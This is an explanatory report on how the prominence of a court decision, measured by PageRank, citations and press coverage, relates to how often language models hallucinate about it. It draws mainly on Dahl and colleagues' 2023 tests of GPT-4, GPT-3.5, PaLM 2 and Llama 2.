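# How the prominence of a case affects what language models recall and invent about constitutional decisions

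## What makes a constitutional decision prominent, and how a model can know it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give false answers more often about less prominent constitutional decisions.

Two 1896 decisions of the United States Supreme Court sit near opposite ends of the scale of prominence. In Plessy v. Ferguson, the Court upheld a Louisiana law that separated railway passengers by race, and histories and textbooks still treat the case as the source of "separate but equal". In Crain v. United States, the Court threw out a conviction because the trial record did not show that the defendant had entered a plea. The Court has since abandoned both rulings, and Fowler and Jeon (2008), in *The authority of Supreme Court precedent*, use the pair to illustrate how one abandoned precedent can matter far more than another. There is a large literature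 on Plessy, but a non-specialist would find little about Crain beyond the opinion itself and the 1914 decision that overruled it.

### Decisions, holdings and citations

A constitutional decision is a court ruling that turns on the meaning of a constitution, for instance on whether a statute or a police search is compatible with it. Most such disputes that reach the US Supreme Court arrive by petition. According to Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, thousands of parties petition each year and the Court agrees to hear a few of them. It takes written and then oral argument, and the justices vote to affirm or reverse the ruling below. In the decade before that study the Court issued 70 to 90 opinions a term, and the study's data include about 28,000 decisions from 1816 to 2015. Many of these do not concern the Constitution,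 since the Court also interprets tax statutes, patent law and the rules of civil procedure. Most measures of prominence mix constitutional and non-constitutional decisions.

The majority opinion gives the Court's reasons. Its holding is the legal rule or conclusion it establishes, which later courts may have to follow. In Plessy, the Court held that a state could require separate railway accommodation for the races as long as it was equal. Where Homer Plessy sat on the train is a fact of the case, not part of the holding. Courts try to follow earlier holdings, a norm called stare decisis, so their opinions often cite older ones.

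A court's opinions are printed in numbered series of volumes called reporters. A citation gives a case's location in a reporter. For example, "163 U.S. 537" refers to page 537 of volume 163 of the *United States Reports*. Lawyers also use "citation" for the act of referring to an earlier case, and measures of prominence count citations in this second sense.

A case's citation can reveal which court decided it. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of how models recall American cases, notes that the *United States Reports* cover only one court, while the *Federal Reporter* covers 13 courts of appeals and the *Federal Supplement* covers 94 district courts. If a question supplies the citation and asks which court decided the case, the citation reveals the answer for a Supreme Court case but leaves 94 possibilities for a district court case. Some of the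 difference in accuracy between famous and obscure courts on that question is therefore due to the citation rather than to memory of the cases.

### What a model holds in memory

A language model takes in text and produces text. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in an enormous body of writing. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make the token that really came next slightly more probable. This leaves the model with tendencies to continue text in certain ways, not a stored copy of the Plessy opinion that it can look up. For example, after the words "Plessy v. Ferguson, 163 U.S." the number 537 has a high probability. Repeated text often leaves a stronger tendency than text that appears once, and text written after the training cutoff, the date at which the training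 data end, leaves none.

The model generates an answer in the same way when the tendency is weak. When asked who wrote the majority opinion in Crain, it still assigns a probability to every possible next token and still produces one. If nothing specific to Crain dominates, the most likely name may be one that often appears with the words "Justice" and "delivered the opinion of the Court", and the resulting sentence looks exactly like a remembered one.

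All this describes closed-book answering, in which the model works from memory alone. If a user pastes the opinion into the conversation or a search tool fetches it, the model can read the opinion instead. The prominence of a case ought to matter much less then, because the text is as complete for Crain as for Plessy. Dahl and colleagues call a false statement "closed-domain" if it conflicts with text the user has supplied, as in a bad summary of an opinion, and "open-domain" if it conflicts with the training text or with the facts of the world. Closed-book questions therefore, confusingly, produce open-domain hallucinations. Dahl and colleagues study only those that conflict with the facts of the world, because they hold that a lawyer cannot tolerate a misstatement of binding law.

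### Errors, hallucinations and abstentions

Prominence can affect hallucinations, abstentions and errors differently. A hallucination is a specific answer that is false, such as naming Justice Holmes as the author of an opinion that Justice Harlan wrote. An abstention is a response to the effect of "I don't know" or "I can't verify that." An error, as tests ordinarily score it, is any response that does not match the answer key, which on many tests includes abstentions as well as hallucinations.

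An invented example shows how the error rate and the hallucination rate can differ. Two models each answer 100 questions about landmark cases, and each gets 95 right and gives 5 false answers. Each is then asked 100 questions about obscure cases and gets only 40 right. The first model gives false answers to the other 60, while the second gives 10 false answers and declines to answer 50. Declined questions count as errors, so the error rate rises from 5 to 60 percent for both models, and their prominence gradients (the rise in a model's error or hallucination rate as prominence falls) are identical for errors. The hallucination rate rises from 5 to 60 percent for the first model but only from 5 to 10 percent for the second. Although both models lose the same amount of accuracy on obscure cases, the second is much less likely to mislead a user.

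Dahl and colleagues score an abstention as a non-hallucination. They report that abstentions were rare in the 2023 models they tested, so errors and hallucinations are almost the same in their data. That may not be true of a model trained to decline more often. A comparison between models from different years has to report abstentions separately to distinguish better memory from greater caution.

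A model can also answer correctly without knowing the case. Katz and colleagues coded 16,718 of 28,009 Supreme Court cases as affirmances, so a model that always answered "affirmed" would be right about 60 percent of the time. It would be far less likely to guess a case's volume and page number correctly.

### PageRank, step by step

The usual yardstick for a case's prominence in this research is PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders devised to rank web pages. Applied to law, it treats each case as a page and each citation as a link. The score of case *i* is

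$$PR(i) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_{j \to i} \frac{PR(j)}{L(j)}$$

where *N* is the number of cases in the network, the sum runs over the cases *j* that cite *i*, and *L(j)* is the number of cases that *j* cites. The constant *d*, the damping factor, is usually 0.85. One can picture a reader who wanders through the law reports. With probability 0.85 the reader follows a random citation out of the current opinion, and with probability 0.15 jumps to a case picked at random from the whole collection. A case's PageRank is the share of time the reader spends on it in the long run. As *PageRank* (2010), a history of the method, explains, three things raise the score: receiving many links, receiving them from pages that link to few others, and receiving them from pages with high scores of their own.

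Take four cases. A dates from 1950 and cites nothing in the network. B (1960) cites A. C (1970) cites B. D (1980) cites both B and C. The reader who arrives at A has no citation to follow, and the standard remedy is to treat A as if it cited all four cases equally. Every case then starts with the same basic amount, *s*, made up of the random jump and a quarter of what A passes on:

$$s = \frac{0.15}{4} + 0.85 \times \frac{PR(A)}{4}$$

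The calculation starts with the newest case, D, which receives no citations and scores *s*. C receives half of D's weight, so it scores *s* + 0.85 × 0.5*s* = 1.425*s*. B receives the other half of D's weight and all of C's, so it scores *s* + 0.85 × (0.5*s* + 1.425*s*) = 2.636*s*. A receives all of B's weight, so it scores *s* + 0.85 × 2.636*s* = 3.241*s*. The four scores must add up to 1, so 8.302*s* = 1 and *s* is 0.1205.

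| Case | Cites | Citations received | PageRank | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1950) | nothing | 1 | 0.390 | 75 |
| B (1960) | A | 2 | 0.318 | 50 |
| C (1970) | B | 1 | 0.172 | 25 |
| D (1980) | B, C | 0 | 0.120 | 0 |

A has half as many citations as B but scores higher, because B is an important case and its whole weight goes to A. A also scores more than twice as high as C, though each has one citation. Without the remedy for A's missing citations, the scores would all shrink in the same proportion and add up to 0.31, so the order and the percentiles would not change.

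The last column gives each case's percentile, which is the percentage of cases with a lower raw score, as defined in the Caselaw Access Project's *Data Formats*, the documentation for a large digital collection of American case law. The highest-scoring of four cases can only reach 75, but in a collection of millions the top case comes very close to 100. A case that nobody has cited gets no score in the project's collection and counts as 0. Dahl and colleagues took their prominence scores from this collection and found that hallucinations become rarer as the percentile rises.

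The collection holds state as well as federal cases, so by the project's definition a Supreme Court decision at the 90th percentile outranks nine in ten American cases, a much lower bar than outranking nine in ten of the Court's own decisions. Equal steps in percentile also don't represent equal steps in influence. Fowler, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Network Analysis and the Law*, traced the citations among 26,681 Supreme Court majority opinions and found a median of 5 citations received, an upper quartile of 11 and a maximum of 355. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile of that distribution therefore takes 6 more citations, while moving from the 75th percentile to the top takes another 344.

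PageRank also favours older cases. Cases cite earlier ones, so rank flows towards early decisions, and a new decision has had no time to collect citations. For scientific papers, *Identification of milestone papers through time-balanced network centrality* (2016) found that plain PageRank fails to pick out recent milestones and matches an age-corrected version only about 15 years after publication. Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization, the 2022 decision that ended the federal right to abortion, was world news on the day it was issued, when no later case had yet cited it.

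### Where the measures part company

The simplest alternative is to count citations. The worked example shows how a count and a PageRank score can diverge, and the gap can be much larger in real networks. *Early identification of important patents through network centrality* (2017) reports one patent that ranked sixth by PageRank with 16 citations, and another that ranked 38th with a single citation, from a high-scoring patent that cited nothing else. In American federal law, *The Determinants of Judicial Promotion* (2026) uses a network of 740,887 cases to study what predicts a judge's promotion. The average PageRank of a judge's opinions predicted promotion (a coefficient of 0.230, p = 0.025), but the raw number of citations to them did not (−0.036, p = 0.677). This result shows that the two measures carry different information, but it doesn't settle which is better for cases, because it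 concerns judges' careers.

A citation count also depends on who is citing. HeinOnline (2018), a legal database, ranked Supreme Court decisions separately by citations in articles and by citations in later court decisions.

| Rank | By citing articles | By citing court decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brown v. Board of Education (23,395) | Anderson v. Liberty Lobby (146,042) |
| 2 | Roe v. Wade (21,692) | Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (137,814) |
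| 3 | Griswold v. Connecticut (18,736) | Celotex v. Catrett (134,545) |
| 4 | Miranda v. Arizona (14,740) | Strickland v. Washington (108,480) |
| 5 | New York Times v. Sullivan (13,492) | Ashcroft v. Iqbal (108,107) |

Only Miranda and Terry v. Ohio appear in the top 25 of both lists. Brown, which struck down racial segregation in public schools, ranks first on the scholars' list but is missing from the courts' list. The 25th case on the courts' list has 19,811 citations, so courts have cited Anderson at least seven times as often as Brown.

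Few people outside the legal profession could say what Anderson decided. Anderson and Celotex concern summary judgment, the point at which a judge may end a lawsuit without a trial. Twombly and Iqbal concern how much detail a complaint must contain to survive a motion to dismiss. Empirical SCOTUS's *Roberts Court Jurisprudence* (2023) attributes these cases' lead in citations to their role in setting the threshold tests for bringing a lawsuit, which lower courts recite repeatedly. Constitutional cases can be cited heavily for the same reason. Strickland sets the test for when a defence lawyer's work was so poor that it violated the right to counsel, and Anders v. California, with 48,645 citing decisions, governs what an appointed lawyer must do before abandoning an appeal as hopeless. Neither is nearly as well known to the public as Brown.

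Citation counts are also less reliable than they seem. In 2023, Empirical SCOTUS used Westlaw to count about 325,000 citations to Anderson, more than double HeinOnline's figure from five years earlier. New decisions can hardly explain the whole difference, and the two databases probably cover different material. HeinOnline's list of the cases most cited in articles also seems to contain an indexing error. It ranks Talbot v. Seeman, an 1801 dispute over the salvage of a ship, twelfth, but Marbury v. Madison, the foundation of judicial review, begins later in the same volume of the reports and is missing from the top 25.

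Political scientists have developed authority scores for Supreme Court cases. Fowler and Jeon, and Fowler and colleagues in a companion study, follow a method of the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and give every case an authority score and a hub score. A case's authority score is proportional to the sum of the hub scores of the cases that cite it, and its hub score is proportional to the sum of the authority scores of the cases it cites. In a network of five abortion rulings, Roe, which the other four all cite, has the highest authority score (0.66) and a hub score of zero, while Planned Parenthood v. Casey, the latest of the five, has the highest hub score and an authority score of zero. PageRank divides an opinion's weight among the cases it cites, so an opinion that cites a hundred cases gives each a hundredth of its weight. Kleinberg's method does not divide the weight, so the same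 opinion may be a strong hub that raises the authority scores of all hundred.

Raw citation counts explain less than a quarter of the variation in authority percentiles (R² = 0.226), although part of the unexplained variation must come from fitting a straight line between a percentile and a very skewed count. Authority scores agree well with lawyers' views of which cases are landmarks. Fowler and Jeon found that a rise of one standard deviation in authority rank multiplies the odds that a case appears in the *Oxford Guide to United States Supreme Court Decisions* by 4.33, compared with 1.84 for the raw count. Speiser v. Randall, a 1958 free-speech decision in their top ten, already ranked that high in a network cut off before 1979, but *Congressional Quarterly*'s guide to the Court did not list it as important until its 1997 edition.

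The scores follow the Court's agenda, however, which can differ greatly from the public's. In 2005, most of the twenty leading authorities were First Amendment cases. Cantwell v. Connecticut, on religious canvassing, ranked first, and Brown was not among the twenty. If the data had stopped in 1955, nineteen of the top twenty would have concerned Congress's power over interstate commerce. *Large-scale structure of time evolving citation networks* (2007) describes the same pattern across the Court's history, in which one set of cases holds the top places for a long period and then a different set quickly replaces it.

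Press coverage measures attention at the moment of decision. Epstein and Segal (2000), in *Measuring Issue Salience*, proposed media coverage as a gauge of how much an issue mattered to the justices at the time, and researchers since have mostly used their simplest version, whether the *New York Times* put the case on its front page. About 15 percent of decisions made the front page the next day, according to *The Language of Newspaper Coverage of the US Supreme Court*. The measure treats all front-page stories alike, whether modest or historic, and depends on one newspaper's editors. Collins and Cooper, in *Case Salience and Media Coverage of Supreme Court Decisions*, give the example of Whren v. United States, a ruling on traffic stops that made the front pages of the *Chicago Tribune* and the *Los Angeles Times* but not of the *New York Times*. Their own measure counts stories on any page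 of four newspapers. Front-page coverage is also a weak predictor of whether the Supreme Court will later cite a case. Fowler and colleagues found that it raised the probability of a citation in a given year by 30 percent, while the highest possible authority score raised it by 249 percent.

The length of a case's Wikipedia article and the number of people who open it are both measures of present-day attention. Page views jump when a case returns to the news, and they can rise tenfold while the article stays the same length. The most direct measure is the number of documents in a model's training corpus that name the case. This count is possible only where the developer has published the corpus, and the leading commercial developers keep theirs private. Counting names is also difficult. A search for "Brown" also finds the colour and the common surname, the United States is a party to thousands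 of cases, and a history book can spend a chapter on a ruling while using its formal name once.

### Why a citation is not a unit of training text

What a model can recall about a case presumably depends on the amount and variety of text about that case in its training data, which none of these measures records.

Citation counts treat a passing mention and a long discussion alike. Fowler and colleagues note that the average Supreme Court decision receives about nine citations from later decisions of the Court, and that only about one of the nine discusses the case in substance. The others mostly cite the case as support for a proposition. A hundred thousand such references to Anderson would give a model many examples of "477 U.S. 242" and the wording of the summary-judgment standard, but very little about the lawsuit itself, in which a political group called Liberty Lobby sued the columnist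 Jack Anderson over unflattering magazine articles. A model could therefore be excellent on the citation and legal standard of a heavily cited case but poor on its facts.

Much legal writing also lies outside any citation network, including textbooks, encyclopedias, news reports, students' summaries and arguments on internet forums. Plessy and Brown appear in this writing much more often than Anders does. Newspaper measures capture only a small part of it, from a single day, and a newspaper's archive may not have reached the training data. Developers also filter the text, remove duplicates and give some sources extra weight, so even a perfect count of what exists on the internet would differ from what a given model was trained on. Obscure decisions are still seldom missing from the training data. American opinions are in the public domain, and Dahl and colleagues take it as known that models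 train on them. Most large models have probably trained on the full opinion in Crain at least once.

PageRank is thus a noisy measure of exposure. Such noise usually makes a relationship look flatter than it is, so accuracy may well rise more steeply with the amount of training text than with PageRank. But PageRank also correlates with a case's age, its subject and the clarity of the rule it laid down, and any of these could make a case easier to answer questions about. It is therefore more useful to compare cases on which the measures disagree. If a model knows the facts of Loving v. Virginia, the interracial marriage case that scholars cite heavily and courts much less, better than it knows the facts of Anders, then writing about a case improves the model's recall more than citations by courts do.

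## Asking models direct questions about decided cases

The main measurement of the prominence gradient comes from asking models closed-book questions about real, named cases and checking the answers. Dahl and colleagues ran more than 800,000 such queries on four models from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2, and the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. All four are long out of date, so their error rates don't describe current models, but the way the errors vary from case to case is still the best evidence of its kind.

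The researchers drew 5,000 cases from each of three levels of the federal courts: the Supreme Court (1794 to 2015); the courts of appeals (1895 to 2019), which set the law for their regions; and the district courts (1932 to 2019), where most federal lawsuits begin. They sampled by year, and in the lower courts also by circuit or state, so that no period or region would dominate. They did not separate constitutional cases from the rest, so their gradient describes Supreme Court decisions in general. Applying it to constitutional ones is an inference, though a reasonable one.

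### Fourteen tasks

Dahl and colleagues sorted fourteen tasks into three levels of difficulty. The easy tasks cover information found in a case's heading: whether the case exists, which court decided it, its citation and who wrote the opinion. The moderate tasks require some knowledge of the opinion or its later treatment: whether the court affirmed or reversed, any sentence from the text, any precedent it cites, and the year the Supreme Court overruled it. The hard tasks cover whether two cases agree with each other, and a case's facts, procedural posture (how the dispute reached that court), later history, core legal question and central holding.

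The researchers asked most questions in two forms. In the zero-shot form, the model sees only the question. In the three-shot form, it first sees three solved examples, mostly about landmark cases such as Brown v. Board of Education and McCulloch v. Maryland. The examples show the model what format to use and make it less likely to decline to answer. The main results use the three-shot form, except for the last five hard tasks, which have only a zero-shot form.

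### Two ways of catching a false answer

For nine of the tasks, legal databases hold the correct answer. The model answers at temperature zero, a setting at which it always picks the most probable next token, and the hallucination rate is the share of answers that fail to match the database:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{answer}_i \neq \text{key}_i]$$

Abstentions count as zero in this sum.

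No database records the answers to the other five tasks in a form that a program can check. For these, the researchers asked each question twice at temperature one, a setting at which the model picks tokens at random in proportion to their probability, and used GPT-4 to check whether the two answers contradicted each other. For example, a model described the holding of Gunther v. Liverpool and London and Globe Insurance Company once as a limit on what an insurer owes for a lost ship, and once as a rule about when a foreign insurer may sue in federal court. Two of the researchers checked GPT-4's judgments by hand on 100 queries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement with GPT-4 was 0.87 and 0.77, and their agreement with each other was 0.79.

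Dahl and colleagues treat the contradiction rate as a lower bound on the hallucination rate, because a model can give the same false answer twice. For example, GPT-4 contradicted itself in only 8 percent of Supreme Court cases when asked about their later history, but it tended to reply that the litigation ended with the Court's decision. That reply is often false, because the Court sends many cases back to a lower court.

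However, a contradiction proves only that at least one of the two answers is false, so the guaranteed minimum for the share of false answers is half the contradiction rate. Suppose a model gives the true holding half the time and a different false one on every other occasion. Three pairs in four will then contain a contradiction, although only half of the answers are false. The contradiction rate itself is a lower bound on the share of questions that the model gets wrong at least once in two tries. GPT-4's contradiction rate on central holdings was 60 percent, which means that at least 30 percent of its answers were false. The real figure could easily be higher, but this method can't establish it. These five tasks also cover only 100 cases at each court level, which gives a standard error of about five percentage points.

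### How often the models were wrong

Across all questions with database answers, GPT-4 hallucinated 58 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 69 percent and Llama 2 88 percent. The rates for Supreme Court cases alone vary widely by task. The table gives them in percent. The first nine tasks used three-shot prompts, and the last five used zero-shot prompts and report contradiction rates.

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 |
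|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 18 | 3 | 3 | 100 |
| Court | 0 | 0 | 0 | <1 |
| Citation | 69 | 64 | 83 | 95 |
| Author | 80 | 83 | 86 | 88 |
| Affirmed or reversed | 45 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Quotation | 85 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Authority cited | 83 | 92 | 95 | 99 |
| Overruling year | 73 | 98 | 87 | 98 |
| Agreement of two cases | 45 | 46 | 45 | 50 |
| Factual background | 46 | 70 | 95 | 83 |
| Procedural posture | 47 | 65 | 74 | 85 |
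| Later history | 8 | 22 | 81 | 77 |
| Core legal question | 57 | 86 | 87 | 92 |
| Central holding | 60 | 73 | 78 | 92 |

Several of these figures depend as much on the design of the test as on the models. When asked whether real cases existed, Llama 2 answered "No" every time in the three-shot form, perhaps because the last of the three examples is an invented case with the answer "No". Without the examples, it answered "No" for 30 percent of the real cases.

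In the quotation results, every model's three-shot hallucination and abstention rates add up to almost 100 percent, so almost no answer contained a correct quotation. This is strange, because any sentence from any famous opinion would have counted and the matching was meant to tolerate small differences. The text-matching program may be at fault.

The form of the question also mattered on this task, although the researchers' summary reports no substantial difference between the two forms. GPT-4's hallucination rate on quotations was 31 percent in the zero-shot form and 85 percent in the three-shot form. The rate rose because GPT-4 declined to answer only 15 percent of the three-shot questions, compared with 69 percent of the zero-shot ones, and not because its memory had changed.

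### Higher and lower courts

Across all the database tasks combined, models hallucinated least often about Supreme Court cases, more often about courts of appeals cases and most often about district court cases. Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024), the researchers' summary of an earlier version of the study that tested three models, interprets this pattern as a sign that models struggle with local legal knowledge.

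The task that asks which court decided a case produces much of this ordering, because a Supreme Court citation reveals the answer while a district court citation leaves 94 possible courts. The table averages GPT-4's published three-shot rates over the six tasks that all three court levels share, with and without the court task.

| GPT-4, mean of shared tasks (%) | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
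|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, all six tasks | 56 | 61 | 62 |
| Hallucinations, without the Court task | 67 | 63 | 58 |
| Errors (abstentions included), without the Court task | 74 | 81 | 78 |

When the Court task is excluded, GPT-4 hallucinates less often about cases from more obscure courts because it abstains more often. On the three-shot citation task, it abstained for 18 percent of Supreme Court cases, 53 percent of appeals cases and 73 percent of district court cases. Its hallucination rate fell from 69 to 47 to 27 percent, while its share of correct citations fell from about 14 percent to under 1 percent. A reader who looked only at hallucination rates would wrongly conclude that GPT-4 knew district court citations best. The study's general remark that abstentions were rare doesn't hold for this task.

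The other three models seldom declined to answer, and for them the gap between the Supreme Court and the lower courts remains when the Court task is excluded. GPT-3.5 then averages 68 percent for the Supreme Court, 78 for the courts of appeals and 77 for the district courts, while PaLM 2 averages 73, 80 and 80. The models did about equally badly on cases from the two lower levels.

Differences among the regional courts of appeals are smaller still, and the colour scale on Dahl and colleagues' map runs only from 68 to 76 percent. For cases decided after 1981, the four models together did best on the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, and on the Second, Third and First Circuits in the north-east. They did worse on the circuits in the middle of the country and worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally regard as the most influential of these courts. Dahl and colleagues call the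 D.C. Circuit result counterintuitive and don't explain it. In the earlier version without GPT-4, the D.C. Circuit came out average and the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, was among the best. Because adding one model changed the ranking this much, the ranking is poor evidence on whether models do better with more prominent courts.

At the district level, the models did well on New York, as expected, but also on Hawaii and Idaho. Hawaii and Idaho each have only one federal district, so a model that can infer the state from the parties' names can also identify the court.

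### The prominence curve

The most direct test compares Supreme Court cases with each other. Dahl and colleagues plotted the hallucination rate on all Supreme Court tasks against each case's PageRank percentile, the citation-based score described in the previous section. Hallucinations become rarer as prominence rises. The curve bends sharply downwards near the 90th percentile for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, but not for Llama 2. The researchers published the curve without numerical values, so it shows the shape of the relationship but not how much the rates for a landmark case and a middling one differ.

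They interpret the bend as a bias towards the best-known decisions in American law. Stanford HAI suggests that the bias arises because courts and commentators cite and discuss some cases more often, which gives those cases more space in the training data. The study did not measure training data, so it did not test this hypothesis.

A sharp bend does not necessarily mean that models treat landmark cases as a class apart, because equal steps in percentile are not equal steps in influence. Suppose that every doubling of citations lowered a model's error rate by the same amount. In Fowler and colleagues' citation counts, moving from the median to the 75th percentile takes a little over one doubling, while moving from the 75th percentile to the top takes five. A plot of error rate against percentile would then look nearly flat for most of the range and drop steeply at the end.

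Llama 2's curve may be smoother because the model recalled little about any case. It was wrong on more than 80 percent of citations, authors, quotations and cited authorities for Supreme Court cases, and its three-shot answers about whether a case existed were all wrong, regardless of the case's prominence.

The curve also pools very different tasks. The Court task contributes almost no hallucinations at any level of prominence. The question of whether the Court affirmed or reversed contributes about half, because most of the models were guessing, and the quotation task contributes nearly 100 percent in the three-shot form. Tasks like these flatten the curve. Its slope probably comes mostly from citations, authors and cited authorities, and in each of those a famous case has an advantage that is separate from being better remembered:

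- The citation question gives only the case's name. Many cases share a name, and even Brown v. Board of Education is the name of two decisions, from 1954 and 1955. A model that gives the citation of the better-known namesake is marked wrong when the question concerned the obscure one.
- The authority question accepts any precedent that the opinion cites. A long opinion with a hundred citations is an easier target than a short one with three, and important cases tend to produce long opinions.
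- The author question favours models that guess famous judges, since famous judges wrote many of the famous opinions.

Some direct evidence supports the last of these advantages. All the models named a few justices far more often than their share of opinions warranted. Llama 2 favoured Joseph Story, who wrote the *Amistad* opinion on captives who had seized a slave ship, and PaLM 2 favoured John McLean, whose dissent in Dred Scott is better known than his majority opinions. A model that answered "John Marshall" to every question about the early nineteenth century would be right about McCulloch and Marbury v. Madison without recalling either, but wrong about his colleagues' lesser opinions, so its score would show a prominence gradient.

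### Age and prominence

The models hallucinated most about the Supreme Court's oldest and newest cases and least about those decided under Chief Justice Earl Warren (1953–1969). The published curve does not control for age, so it does not separate the effect of a case's prominence from the effect of its age.

A case's age could bias the prominence curve in either direction. PageRank favours older cases, so recent decisions have low scores, and they also have less text in the training data. If models do badly on recent decisions, the curve becomes steeper for reasons that have little to do with how important those decisions will eventually be. The curve becomes flatter if models do badly on the oldest decisions despite their high scores. The Warren Court produced many of the criminal procedure and civil rights rulings that lawyers still cite and schools still teach, so models' good results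 on its cases might be due to their period, their subjects or their fame.

Comparing cases from the same decade would remove most of this confusion, as would a regression that includes year of decision, opinion length and subject alongside PageRank. The study reports neither. It shows that greater prominence, measured by citations, predicts fewer hallucinations, but not how much of the effect is due to prominence itself.

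### Correcting for guesses

A question with two possible answers makes a model look more knowledgeable than it is. Suppose that a model knows the answer for a share *k* of cases and guesses on the rest, with a probability *g* of guessing right. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = k + (1-k)g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{\text{accuracy} - g}{1-g}$$

With two equally likely answers, *g* is 0.5. GPT-4's zero-shot accuracy on whether the Supreme Court affirmed or reversed was 60 percent, so *k* = (0.60 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.20. This corresponds to recalling the outcome in about 20 percent of cases and guessing in the other 80 percent. Its accuracy for the courts of appeals was 50.6 percent, which corresponds to recalling the outcome in about 1 percent of cases.

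Raw scores can therefore understate large differences in knowledge. The two accuracy figures differ by less than ten points, but the corresponding estimates of knowledge differ by a factor of almost twenty.

The right value of *g* depends on how often the Court reverses. About 60 percent of the cases in Katz and colleagues' data are affirmances. If accuracy were simply the share of correct answers, GPT-4 could have matched its score by always answering "affirm" on cases with that balance, and the result would show almost no knowledge.

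The published figures indicate a different way of scoring, though. In the task on whether two cases agree, 2,839 pairs agree and 2,161 disagree, so always answering "agree" should produce an error rate of 43 percent, and always answering "disagree" one of 57 percent. Llama 2's published error rate is exactly 50 percent with a standard error of zero, which makes sense only if the researchers computed the error rate separately for pairs that agree and pairs that disagree, then averaged the two. A model that always gives the same answer then has an error rate of 50 percent whatever the balance of pairs, so 0.5 is the right value of *g* and the estimate of 20 percent stands.

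This estimate is still generous because the question includes the year of the decision. The Court mostly affirmed in its earlier years and now reverses more often than it affirms, so a model that had learned only this trend could score above 50 percent without knowing any of the cases.

The same correction applies to other tasks. GPT-4's three-shot accuracy of 55 percent on whether two cases agree suggests that it knew the answer for about 10 percent of pairs. It identified an opinion's author 20 percent of the time, but the Court has had nine seats since 1869, so a model that knew only who was sitting in a given year would be right about one time in nine. Correcting for this reduces the score to about 10 percent. On the Court task, GPT-4's corrected scores are about 47 percent for the courts of appeals, where there are 13 possible answers, and 16 percent for the district courts, where there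 are 94. A real difference between these two levels may remain, although clues in the parties' names complicate the comparison.

Questions about whether a case exists need a different correction, because a model that always answers "yes" gets every real case right. So Dahl and colleagues also asked about invented cases with plausible parties and citations, such as "SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong". The table shows how often each model said that real and invented cases existed in the zero-shot form of the question.

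| Accepted as real (%): real cases / invented cases | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80 / 0 | 76 / 3 | 83 / 7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 / 66 | 100 / 80 | 100 / 97 |
| PaLM 2 | 95 / 17 | 98 / 67 | 98 / 71 |
| Llama 2 | 70 / 0 | 84 / 0 | 76 / 0 |

GPT-3.5 accepted nearly everything from the district courts. The difference between its two rates fell from 34 points for the Supreme Court to 3 for the district courts, and PaLM 2's fell from 78 to 28. Both models were much better at recognising real Supreme Court cases than real district court cases, although their raw existence scores were slightly better for the district courts.

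In Dahl and colleagues' zero-shot results, GPT-4 and Llama 2 accepted most of the real cases and almost none of the invented ones. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that both models simply tend to deny that any case exists. The models may have recognized the real cases, or they may have responded to the style of the names, since "SolarFlare Technologies" doesn't sound like a party to a nineteenth-century lawsuit.

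### False premises and misplaced confidence

A user's question may contain a mistake. In 2023, the legal news site SCOTUSblog drew attention to ChatGPT's false claim that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented in Obergefell v. Hodges, the 2015 same-sex marriage ruling, when she joined the majority. To test for such errors, the researchers asked what a named justice had argued in a dissent that the justice never wrote, and in what year the Supreme Court had overruled a case that it had never overruled.

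| Answered as if the premise were true (%) | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented dissent, Supreme Court | 69 | 34 | 99 | 0 |
| Invented dissent, courts of appeals | 84 | 41 | 98 | 2 |
| Invented overruling, Supreme Court | 53 | 82 | 100 | 3 |

GPT-4 was the most accurate model overall, but it accepted invented dissents about twice as often as GPT-3.5. Llama 2's near-perfect score is misleading because the model often rejected the premise by denying that the case or the justice existed, which the researchers counted as a success. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both did worse on cases from the courts of appeals, which is consistent with models being better at spotting false statements about cases they know. The study does not break these results down by the prominence of individual cases.

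Such errors would do less harm if models showed uncertainty about obscure cases. To measure confidence, Dahl and colleagues drew ten answers to each question at temperature one and counted how many agreed with the model's answer at temperature zero. If eight of the ten agree, the confidence is 0.8, and a well-calibrated model would be right on 80 percent of such questions. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. All four models tended to be overconfident. GPT-4 hallucinated least, but its confidence matched its accuracy less closely than that of GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2.

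The author question shows how serious this can be. For Supreme Court cases in the three-shot form, GPT-4 had a calibration error of 0.45 and an accuracy of only 0.20, so it must have repeated its first answer about two-thirds of the time. Asking a second time would have exposed few of its errors, so a test based on self-contradiction can miss many false answers.

Rescaling the confidence scores afterward reduced the error to 0.033 for GPT-4 and 0.035 for Llama 2, but for Llama 2 it did so only by lowering every score below 0.3. A user could learn from those scores to distrust Llama 2 in general, but could not use them to tell its correct answers from its invented ones.

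### Later models

We found no later study that separates closed-book answers by the prominence of the case for models released in 2025 or 2026. The survey chapter *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) still relies on evidence from the 2023 models to describe case-law hallucinations and their link to prominence.

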